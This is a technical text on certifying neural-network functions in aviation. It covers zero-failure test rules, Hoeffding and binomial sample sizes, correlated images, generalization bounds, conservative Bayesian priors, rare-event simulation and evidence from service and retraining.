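Showing that a network meets the 10⁻⁶ limit for a catastrophic condition in a light single-engine airplane would take 3 million hours. Any change to the network restarts the count, because the earlier hours came from a different network. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, makers therefore need other arguments, which are in the next section.

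The 95% confidence level is a property of the test, not the probability that this particular network meets its limit. Raising the confidence level increases the number of trials much less than lowering the limit does. 99% confidence takes 4.6 ÷ p trials, and 99.9% takes 6.9 ÷ p.

The taxiway sign detector has an objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter, so the rule requires about 15,000 encounters without a miss. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights.

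The test also often rejects networks that meet the limit. A network that fails half as often as the limit allows has a 22% chance of completing 3 ÷ p trials without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. To pass with 95% probability, a network must fail almost 60 times less often than the limit allows. A maker who expects its network to be only slightly better than the limit needs a longer test that permits some failures.

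### Tests that allow failures

With k failures in n trials, the exact upper limit is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a 5% probability:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i = 0 to k

When k = 0, this limit is the zero-failure rule. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use the same limit in *Bound to Disagree* and point out that no tighter one exists for a count of independent errors. The next table applies the limit to the sign detector. The last column is for a network assumed to miss 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ of signs. That rate is the binomial result for a miss rate of 0.1 per image, and a quarter of the rate the objective allows.

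| Failures allowed | Encounters required | Highest observed rate, as a share of the objective | Chance that this network passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15,000 | 0% | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 21% | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 32% | 79% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 48% | 95% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 59% | over 99% |

The maker would need three and a half times as many encounters to raise its chance of passing from about 50% to 95%. The observed rate must stay well below the objective even in the longer tests, because a small number of failures gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

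The maker has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 23,700 encounters. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again. Statisticians have designed sequential tests that allow for repeated looks at the data, but the maker must set the rules for these in advance too.

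Trying several networks causes a similar problem. If a maker tests 20 networks whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, each on its own data, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the permitted 5% by the number of networks corrects for this, even if the networks share one test set. For 20 networks, the zero-failure test then takes ln(20 ÷ 0.05) ÷ p, or 6 ÷ p trials, twice as many as for one network.

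### Hoeffding's bound and Pai's sample size

Pai calculates a sample size for a different quantity, the miss rate per image. The tolerance, the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true rates, is 0.012. This is half the difference between the permitted rates of 0.1 in testing and 0.124 in operation. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any independent quantities that lie between fixed limits.

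To derive it, let X be 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, let R be the true miss rate, and choose any positive number s. If the number of misses in n images exceeds nR by at least nε, then e^(s(misses − nR)) is at least e^(snε). The probability of such an excess is therefore at most the average value of the first expression divided by the second. Because the images are independent, that average value is a product of n equal factors, one per image, and Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(s²/8). The probability is thus at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The measured rate can be wrong in either direction, which doubles the result:

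P(|R − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ, the accepted probability of a misleading test set, and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, this is 7.601 ÷ 0.000288, or 26,393 independent images. Pai chose δ to match the safety objective's order of magnitude, but δ is the risk that the test misleads the maker, while the safety objective concerns how often the system misses a sign. The choice of δ has little effect on the sample size because δ enters only through a logarithm. A δ of 0.05 would require about 12,800 images, and a δ of one in a million about 50,400.

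The tolerance has a much larger effect on the number of images required. Random errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of images, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many images. A tolerance of 0.006 requires 106,000 images, and a tolerance of 0.0012 requires 2.6 million.

Pai mentions that a normal approximation would need fewer images. If the measured miss rate is roughly normally distributed around the true one, the required number is

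n ≈ z² · R(1 − R) ÷ ε²

where z is the number of standard deviations that errors exceed with probability δ. For a miss rate of 0.1 and z = 3.29, this gives about 6,800 images. If only an underestimate of the miss rate matters, z is 3.09 and about 6,000 are enough.

Most of the fourfold difference comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every miss rate, including 50%, where results vary most and R(1 − R) is 0.25. At a miss rate of 10%, R(1 − R) is only 0.09, which accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the inequality overstates the probability of large errors.

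Even the smaller number is meant for estimating the miss rate to within 0.012, but the maker only needs to show that the rate is below 0.124. By the exact binomial limit, at most 180 misses in 1,800 independent images would show this with 99.9% confidence. Pai's 26,393 is safe but almost fifteen times larger than necessary for this purpose.

Hoeffding's bound requires too many trials to be useful for rare failures. If no failures occur, showing that the rate is below p at 95% confidence takes 1.5 ÷ p² trials with Hoeffding's bound, compared with 3 ÷ p with the exact limit. For missed signs, that is 37 million encounters instead of 15,000. Engineers should therefore use exact limits for failure counts and reserve Hoeffding's bound for quantities that have a known range but no exact formula, such as position errors.

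### Correlated images

All these numbers count independent samples, but neighboring video frames show nearly the same scene. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would carry as much information. The random error in an average depends on its variance. For n independent images whose errors have variance σ², the variance of the average is σ² ÷ n. If errors t images apart have the correlation ρ(t), it is approximately

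(σ² ÷ n) · (1 + 2 · Σ ρ(t))

The factor in parentheses is the correlation time from the landing project, measured in images. The effective sample size is the number of images divided by this factor.

Half an hour of video at ten images per second contains 18,000 frames. If errors have a correlation time of six seconds, those frames count as only 18,000 ÷ 60, or 300, independent images. If the network made no errors in them, a maker who ignored the correlation would claim an error rate below 0.017%, but the correct bound is 1%. To collect the equivalent of Pai's 26,393 images, the maker would need 1.6 million frames, or 44 hours of video with a sign in view.

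A higher frame rate does not yield independent images any faster. At 30 images per second instead of six, Balduzzi and colleagues could collect their million runway images in 9 hours instead of 46, but the images would be less diverse. With a correlation time of 3 seconds, they would be equivalent to only 11,000 independent images instead of 55,000.

Engineers must estimate the correlation time from the data, and the estimated correlations at long separations are mostly noise. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore sum the correlations only up to a cutoff, typically five correlation times. This makes the estimate more stable, but it can leave out slow changes, such as fading light, that affect an entire flight.

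Rare failures pose a more serious difficulty, because the correlation time of ordinary position errors is a poor guide to how long a complete failure lasts, and a test without failures provides no information about how failures cluster. This is another reason to count each encounter or approach as a single trial. For the sign detector, 15,000 encounters amount to 180,000 images.

### When the approach or the airport is the sample

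Even whole approaches are not independent if something about the airport makes them succeed or fail together. Unusual markings, a confusing road beside the runway or a wrong width in the database affect every approach there. Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that come in equal groups like this:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number from each airport, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two images from the same airport. The landing project's roughly 200,000 real images from 14 airports average about 14,300 per airport. If ρ is only 0.05 and the images are otherwise independent, the effective sample size is about 280. Doubling the number of images from the same airports would barely change it, but spreading the original number over 28 airports would double it to about 560.

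In the extreme case, the network always works at some airports and always fails at others. Each airport then counts as one independent trial, so the zero-failure rule applies to the number of airports. If a network worked at 14 randomly chosen airports, it could still fail at up to 19% of all airports. To reduce this to 5%, the developer would have to test at 59 airports, and to reduce it to 1%, at 299. The real uncertainty is larger because developers rarely choose airports at random, preferring those that are nearby and willing to cooperate.

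A system approved only for listed airports avoids this problem, but flights on the same day still share the weather, and flights by the same aircraft share a camera. The test plan should therefore name the largest group in which failures could plausibly occur together, and the maker should count those groups before counting images.

### Requiring the rate in every condition

A test in representative conditions shows only that the average failure rate is low enough. If an authority wants the same limit in every condition, the maker needs a full-sized test for each:

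| What the maker must show for the sign detector | Failure-free encounters |
| --- | --- |
| Average over all conditions | 15,000 |
| Same limit in each of 10 conditions | 150,000 |
| Same limit in each of 15,625 cells | 234 million |

The last row uses the six parameters with five levels each from the previous section. The 95% confidence applies to each condition separately. For 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, the maker has to divide the 5% allowed error among them, which raises the total from 150,000 to about 265,000 samples.

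These totals assume that the maker can choose the conditions. If low sun occurs in 2% of encounters and the maker only records normal operations, it has to record 750,000 encounters to get 15,000 in low sun.

If an authority accepts an average failure rate across conditions, the maker can set looser limits for rare ones. For example, it could allow the detector to miss a fraction of 1.25 × 10⁻³ of signs in low sun and 1.79 × 10⁻⁴ in other light. Weighted by 2% and 98%, these rates add up to the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Showing that the detector meets both limits takes about 2,400 encounters in low sun and 16,800 in other light, or 19,200 in total, compared with 30,000 if the strict limit applied to both. This is 4,200 more than the basic test requires, but it provides a separate guarantee for low sun, where the detector is most likely to fail.

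The reduction in samples is justified only if low sun occurs in no more than 2% of encounters. An aircraft based where it occurs in 10% could miss 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ of signs while meeting both limits. A limit that holds in every condition does not depend on how often each condition occurs, which is a reason for authorities to ask for it even though it requires more samples.

### Guarantees from the training data

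Test images are expensive, and developers usually have many more training images. Pai suggests that the Hoeffding calculation can give the required size of either set. But the formula applies only to a network that developers fixed before drawing the samples, so it doesn't apply to the training set, because training fits the network to those images.

The correction for testing 20 networks also works here, with all the networks that training could have produced in place of the 20. If there are M of them, the probability that any network with a failure rate above p gets all n training images right is at most M(1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the maker needs

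n ≈ (ln M + 3) ÷ p

A network with a million parameters of 8 bits each has 2^8,000,000 possible versions, so ln M is about 5.5 million, and the 3 in the zero-failure rule becomes about 5.5 million. With a million training images and no errors, the bound guarantees only that the network's error rate is below 99.6%. This is barely better than what researchers call a vacuous bound, which permits an error rate of 100% or more.

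Such a calculation is called a generalization bound, because it limits the generalization gap. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends the idea to parameters that can take infinitely many values. It is the largest number of inputs for which networks of a given type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If that number exceeds the number of training images, the network could have fitted any labels, so fitting the correct ones gives no guarantee about new images. Modern networks often have more parameters than training images, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that VC-type bounds for them are usually vacuous.

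These networks still often do well on new images. The bounds are so loose because they must hold for every network of a given type, including those that memorize their training images and fail on all others. Ordinary training seldom produces such networks.

PAC-Bayes bounds take into account which networks training actually favors. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct.") Before seeing the data, developers choose a probability distribution P over possible networks. Training turns it into a new distribution Q, and the system draws a network from Q at random. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues give, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

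average error in operation ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n ÷ δ)) ÷ 2n)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution. The bound is tight if training moved it only a little. With a million images and δ = 0.001, the added term stays below Pai's tolerance of 0.012 only if the divergence is less than about 270, which is a severe restriction for a network with millions of parameters. The result also applies to the randomly drawn networks, not to a single fixed network like the one an aircraft would carry.

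Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed entering generalization bounds directly into hazard analyses. If a bound was too high, developers would add training data and repeat the process. They acknowledged that the best bounds of the time still differed from measured errors by orders of magnitude. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound from that period for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It guaranteed just over 5% accuracy for a network with a measured accuracy of 65%.

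Bazinet and colleagues have since obtained usable bounds for unmodified networks. They train a second, simpler network whose error rate has a good bound, then count how often the two networks disagree on new images, which don't need labels. The original network's error rate is at most the simpler network's plus the rate at which the two disagree, and the exact binomial formula gives an upper limit on that disagreement rate.

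The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs of ten kinds of objects. The table compares the new bounds, which hold with 99% probability, with two older types. The second row was calculated with the exact binomial limit for the 10,000 images in each standard test set.

| Basis of the bound | Digits | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Measured test error) | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Separate test set | 0.7% | 6.4% |
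| Simpler network trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Simpler network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Simpler network that compresses into few bits | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Simpler network trained on a few selected images | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Older: division of the inputs into regions | 87% | 91% |
| Older: size of the network's parameters | 3 × 10⁸% | 4 × 10²¹% |

For the photographs, even the best of the new bounds is three times the measured error, while an ordinary test set gives a bound only 10% above that error. The best new bound also depends on test data, because its simpler network learned from a random part of the images, leaving the rest to test it. Similarly, for the PAC-Bayes result, the developers first trained the simpler network on 60% or 70% of the photographs and used the result as the starting distribution. The remaining photographs changed this distribution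 very little, with a divergence of about 1.6, so they served almost as a test set.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports better results for the method that divides inputs into regions. Than and Phan applied it to 30 networks trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, the largest with 600 million parameters. Every bound was below 100%, and one large network with a measured error of 20% had a bound of 30%. Bazinet and colleagues got 91% from this type of bound on their small photographs, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The method therefore seems to depend heavily on the dataset and on how developers choose the regions. With the number of regions that Than and Phan suggest, halving the gap between the bound and the measured error takes about sixteen times as many images, compared with four times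 for Hoeffding's bound.

A bound computed from a separate test set avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the network's complexity. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes it as a simple confidence interval for a binomial count. Its main disadvantage is that the test images can't be used for training, which should matter most when data are scarce. But Foong and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, found that the tightest test-set bounds gave better guarantees than PAC-Bayes even in simple artificial tasks with around 30 examples. In November 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* still described the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from separate test data.

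The gap matters more in aviation than in most fields. A bound of 17% for a network that is wrong 6% of the time would exceed the sign detector's permitted miss rate of 12.4% per image, and it is far above a failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Both kinds of bound assume that the samples are independent and come from the intended operation, so a better theory of generalization would not remove the need for representative data.

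Balduzzi and colleagues recommend using test data for the guarantee and complexity-based bounds to look for overfitting and needlessly complex designs. They compare testing to running a conventional program, and using the bounds to inspecting its code. The MLEAP Consortium tried several generalization bounds on its aviation tasks and got precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. It also warns that some measures based on parameter size are negatively correlated with generalization, so a developer who used them to choose between two networks could pick the worse one.

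## Arguing for failure rates too low to test

Under the zero-failure rule in the previous section, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need ten years to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a thousand years to demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks, and two papers from 1993 explain why better testing methods do not solve it.

### Why testing runs out

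Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

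Reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs and then extrapolate it, also require impractically long testing. At ten inputs per second, the requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take 340,000 years of testing. The best of the six programs in the experiment would still need 45,000 years.

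Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. Testing a system that receives one input per day would take only 1.3 years at 0.1 seconds per input. An automatic landing happens only once per flight, and testers could run a billion approaches in 3.2 years at the same speed, but they would have to simulate those approaches, so the result would depend on the simulator.

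Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what engineers can conclude from a test without failures. They assume that the failure rate is constant and that the engineer has no prior opinion about it, giving every possible rate the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more hours without one is

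t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. Its chance of surviving is 95% for only the next 53 hours, and 0.1% for the next million. The zero-failure rule gives a similar result, because a system with the highest failure rate the rule allows would fail three times on average in a second test of the same length.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also calculate what an engineer would have to believe before testing. In one of their examples, the engineer wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. The engineer must already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

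A good record with earlier products gives only limited support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and engineers had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need ultra-reliable software. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which assessors could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

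### The argument that no image set is large enough

A more recent argument concerns image data specifically and applies even to modest failure rates. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, conclude that test images can't establish a network's failure rate in most domains. They reason as follows:

1. A camera could record so many different images (at least 10⁴⁰⁰ at a moderate resolution) that nobody can list them all.
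2. Without a list, developers can't draw a random sample. They choose categories, such as sunny and rainy scenes, and fill them with whatever images they can get.
3. The chance that an image enters such a dataset may be related to how difficult it is for the network. Sunny scenes, for example, are easier both to collect and to interpret.
4. The dataset can't reveal how strong this relation is, and collecting more images in the same way doesn't remove it.

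As evidence for the third premise, they cite classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled these by the same process as the original ones. To show the consequences, they use a formula for the expected squared error of the measured accuracy:

E[ρ²] · (N − 1) ÷ n · (1 − n ÷ N) · σ²

Here N is the number of possible images, n the number in the test set, and σ² the variance of the network's results. The correlation ρ measures how strongly an image's selection is related to whether the network handles it correctly. If ρ is about 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images, the test result is no more accurate than one from a random sample of 100 images.

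This example is misleading for ordinary test sets. According to a bound in the same paper, E[ρ²] can't exceed n ÷ (N − n). For a million images out of 10²⁰, the correlation can therefore be at most about 10⁻⁷, so a value of 0.1 is impossible. The formula shows that the error depends on how developers selected the images, not that they need half of all images. For example, if low sun occurs in 2% of operation but in only 1% of the test images, the sign detector from the first section appears to miss 1.4% of signs instead of 1.8%, even in a test set of a billion images.

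Makers can compensate for a biased selection of test samples by collecting more of them, if they can put an upper limit on the bias. Suppose they can argue that no kind of dangerous encounter is more than ten times rarer in the test set than in operation. The failure rate in the test is then at least a tenth of the real one, so ten times as many samples are enough. For missed signs, that means 150,000 encounters instead of 15,000. Collecting more samples does not compensate for conditions that had no chance of being included.

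The first premise is true but matters little by itself, because the size of a random sample depends on the failure rate and not on the number of possible images. A narrower operating domain mainly weakens the second premise. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, these images can serve as a random sample for that hospital, though not for others. The maker of a landing system approved only for listed airports could get similar data if every equipped aircraft recorded every approach for a year. The third premise would largely no longer apply either, because nobody would choose the images. The maker would still have to assume that later years bring similar weather, traffic and cameras.

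A less demanding role makes biased selection easier to tolerate but doesn't reduce the bias. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to cases where someone must show that a failure rate is below a threshold, which makers don't have to do for minor conditions. For a limit of 10⁻⁵, makers may be able to build in a tenfold margin. At 10⁻⁹, even a random sample would have to be too large to collect, so the argument adds little to what Butler and Finelli had shown. It matters most for limits between these two, where a maker could collect enough images and might then trust the result too much.

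### Taking the worst prior

Testing alone can't support a claim of an extremely low failure rate, so the remaining confidence has to come from what assessors believed beforehand. In Bayesian inference, they express this belief as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. Few people could justify a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts they can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those parts, it uses the one that gives the worst result.

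Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, need only one number, the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults and so will never fail dangerously. They prove that in the worst prior, the remaining probability of 1 − P all falls on a single failure rate q. After k trials without a failure, the probability that the next m trials also succeed is

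[P + (1 − P) · (1 − q)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P) · (1 − q)ᵏ]

Assessors choose the q that makes this as small as possible. That q is neither very high nor very low, because a very high failure rate would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and a very low one would hardly matter afterwards.

Take a landing system with P = 0.9 that has completed 1,000 approaches without a failure, and ask about the next 1,000. The worst q is about 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. A system with this failure rate has a 48.7% chance of surviving 1,000 approaches and a 23.7% chance of surviving 2,000. The result is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487), or 97.4%. The same calculation for other priors and periods gives:

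| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Next 100 approaches | Next 1,000 | Next 10,000 | Next 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% | 11% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The test of 1,000 successful approaches makes a large difference over short periods, where the prior matters less. Over 100,000 approaches, it barely changes the result from the prior.

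This method can still support a claim about the life of a whole fleet. In the first section's example, a condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ would occur 0.09 times on average over the life of 1,000 airplanes, so there is a 91% chance that it never occurs. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults already meets the requirement behind that limit. They add that authorities would probably want more, because there would still be a 10% chance that the system has such faults, and it might then fail on one flight in 100. A moderate amount of testing can rule out a failure rate that high.

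A prior that looks pessimistic can make an assessor overconfident. Suppose an assessor with P = 0.9 assumes that a faulty system fails in half of all approaches. After ten successes, the assessor would be 99.99% sure that the system has no faults, since such a bad system would almost certainly have failed by then. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, also warns that naive attempts at caution can have this effect. The worst prior also depends on the claim, so assessors have to recalculate it for each one.

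### What could justify the prior for a network

For conventional software, the prior can come from development assurance. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that this explains how aviation certification already works. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D, and meeting more objectives gives assessors more confidence that the software has no faults. To quantify that confidence, the paper proposes asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a relevant fault.

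This argument doesn't apply directly to neural networks. A finished network still gets some images wrong, so the probability P that it is free of errors is practically zero. If P is zero and assessors have no other prior knowledge, the worst-case result is also zero, however long the test.

However, Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that violate the safety requirements. A network that misses a runway in one image has no fault in this sense if the tracking software compensates for the miss. The prior would then be the probability that no sequence of images within the operating domain causes the complete system to give dangerous guidance without a warning. A formal proof or an independent monitor could support belief in such a system. Test accuracy alone could not, because it doesn't measure performance in conditions that the test left out.

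A development record could also support it, but slowly. By the formula above, reaching a prior of 90% from the record alone would require eight earlier systems built in the same way, all free of dangerous faults. Establishing that even one of them was free of such faults would require a long period of service.

A weaker prior is easier to defend but loses much of its value over long periods. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that the system fails at a rate of one in a million approaches, rather than 90% sure that it never fails. The worst-case probability of no failure is still about 90% over the next 1,000 approaches, but it drops to about 33% over the next million.

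Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many successful trials an assessor with little prior confidence needs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. An assessor who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely needs 4,602. An assessor who assigns probabilities only to three broad ranges of failure probability, and takes the worst prior consistent with these, needs between 39,000 and 47,000. For some choices of the ranges, a single failure rules out the claim, no matter how many successes follow.

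These results also assume that trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even slight dependence between trials can have a significant effect, so for a camera system each trial should at least be a complete approach rather than a single image.

### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can run many more approaches than any fleet can fly, but even simulation is too slow if engineers just wait for failures to occur. If each run fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in N runs is Np, and the relative error of the estimated failure rate is about 1 ÷ √(Np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100 ÷ p runs. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is 10¹¹ runs, which would occupy 10,000 processors for almost four months at one second per run.

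Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for this. Engineers draw inputs from a distribution Q in which dangerous conditions are frequent, instead of the operational distribution P. A failure on input x counts only as P(x) ÷ Q(x) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) · Σ 1(x) · P(x) ÷ Q(x)

Suppose the guidance fails whenever a normally distributed error exceeds six standard deviations in one direction, which happens in about one approach in a billion. If engineers shift the distribution so that its average lies at six standard deviations, half of the runs fail. To correct for the shift, they count a failure exactly at the limit as 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of a failure. About 690 runs are then enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%.

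Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages. For a taxiing aircraft, the stages could be increasing distances from the centerline. Engineers save the state of every run that reaches the first distance, start new runs from these states, and repeat this for each stage. If there are nine stages and one run in ten completes each, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹. When the stages are independent, about 8,100 runs per stage are enough to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

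| Method | Runs for a 10% error at 10⁻⁹ |
| --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 100 billion |
| Splitting into nine stages | 73,000 partial runs |
| Importance sampling with the best shift | 690 |

The last two rows are ideal cases, in which engineers already know how the system fails. The shifted simulation almost never produces errors beyond six standard deviations in the other direction. If those errors are equally dangerous, the estimate is half the true value, but its reported error is still 10%. Splitting works poorly for failures that don't develop gradually. If a wrong runway width in the database makes the guidance wrong from the first image, there are no intermediate stages to restart from. Splitting also needs randomness during each run, such as gusts, because a frozen network given identical images will repeat the same flight.

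Neither method corrects errors in the simulator or in the assumed inputs, and small errors there can have large effects. If the real standard deviation in the example is 10% larger than the simulated one, the failure rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 25 times the estimate. Omitting even a rare condition can have a larger effect. If the guidance always fails in a situation missing from the simulator, and that situation arises in one approach in a million, the true failure rate is a thousand times the estimate. A simulated rate of 10⁻⁹ is therefore credible only if the maker can show that the simulator is wrong about no more than roughly one approach in a billion, which is as hard to test as the original claim.

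*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, a simulation study by He, Yu and other researchers at NASA and Boeing, shows how easily such an omission could occur. It examined a network that uses a wing-mounted camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centerline. The researchers' software fits a simple statistical model to completed simulation runs and uses it to choose new runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. Like importance sampling, this concentrates runs where failures are likely, but the aim was to map the failures, not to calculate how often they occur.

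The developers had trained the network on images from 9 AM. In one experiment, a run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centerline. The success rate was high from about 9 AM to 1 PM and then dropped sharply, because part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway. In another experiment, a black square 10 pixels wide simulated dirt on the lens. It made little difference in most positions but severely disrupted the steering when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

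To turn these results into a failure rate, He and colleagues would need to know how often aircraft taxi at each time of day and how often dirt lands on each part of the lens. The simulator would also have to render every relevant effect. If it had omitted the wing's shadow, the results would presumably have shown no sharp drop after 1 PM, and a rare-event method would have produced a precise but incorrect failure rate.

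### Evidence from service

Real flights include effects that nobody thought to simulate. A manufacturer can collect data on them through advisory use, where a pilot sees the system's output but remains in charge, or through silent running, where the system processes real images in flight and nobody acts on the results.

Even large fleets provide limited evidence. According to Rushby and colleagues, the Airbus A320 family had flown over 62 million flights by 2014. If a landing system had been used on all of them without a failure, we could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 21 million flights. For a catastrophic condition that can arise only during landing, the limit of 10⁻⁹ applies per flight, so the demonstrated rate would still be 48 times too high. The 3 million failure-free hours needed for light single-engine airplanes are more realistic, since 20,000 aircraft each flying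 150 hours a year would accumulate them in one year.

Someone also has to notice the failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to do this for a monitor that can intervene in a vehicle's driving. The vehicle records each decision along with the software version, the inputs and the conditions. If a decision didn't change the course of events, analysts can judge it by what happened next. If the monitor braked, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. The paper also shows that when records count failures without separating false alarms from misses, assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims even if they try to be cautious.

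Silent running mostly avoids the need for such reconstructions because the output never affects the flight. For a landing system, software could compare the estimated position with satellite navigation on every approach. This would test the network's estimates well, but it would hardly test the complete control loop. The aircraft follows the pilot's path, so the test doesn't show how the system would respond to the effects of its own errors.

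Rushby and colleagues describe how confidence could grow in stages. When an aircraft type enters service, authorities need confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft flying by then. That experience then supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet. With a prior of 90% and 1,000 test flights, the table above gives 97% confidence for the first 1,000 flights in service. As long as no failure occurs, the same 97% applies to the next 2,000 flights, the next 4,000 and so on. After sixteen doublings, the total passes 62 million flights. The probability of any failure over the entire period is at most 10%, so the risks of the individual stages don't simply add up.

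All of this depends on the prior. If the prior is too optimistic, passengers bear the risk during the early stages. That is a good reason to complete those stages in silent or advisory use.

Experience from one role counts only partly toward another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that moves to a setting where difficult situations make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, the conservative confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to 90%, and more would add little, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how much old evidence can contribute. An aircraft system that moves from advising pilots to flying autonomously may face harder situations, and its old record would then count for less.

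### When the model is retrained

Retraining makes past evidence less relevant, even if the setting stays the same. A programmer can sometimes confine a repair to a few lines of code, but retraining usually changes parameters that affect the output for every image. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

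Recorded images make this easier for networks than for many other systems. Developers can run the new network on every stored approach and count how often it makes a dangerous error that the old one did not. The new failure rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of these new errors. To keep a claim of about 10⁻⁷ per approach, developers would need about 30 million independent stored approaches with no new dangerous errors. Approaches used for retraining don't count, and neither do images from a camera that the aircraft no longer carries. Replaying images also can't show how the new network would have steered the aircraft.

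If a failure prompted the retraining, it is more cautious to keep counting that failure and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the old record and start again from zero. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites this earlier result. With the uniform prior from their example, the required total rises from 4,602 trials to 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two. This rule protects against a fix that didn't work, but not against one that introduced a worse fault.

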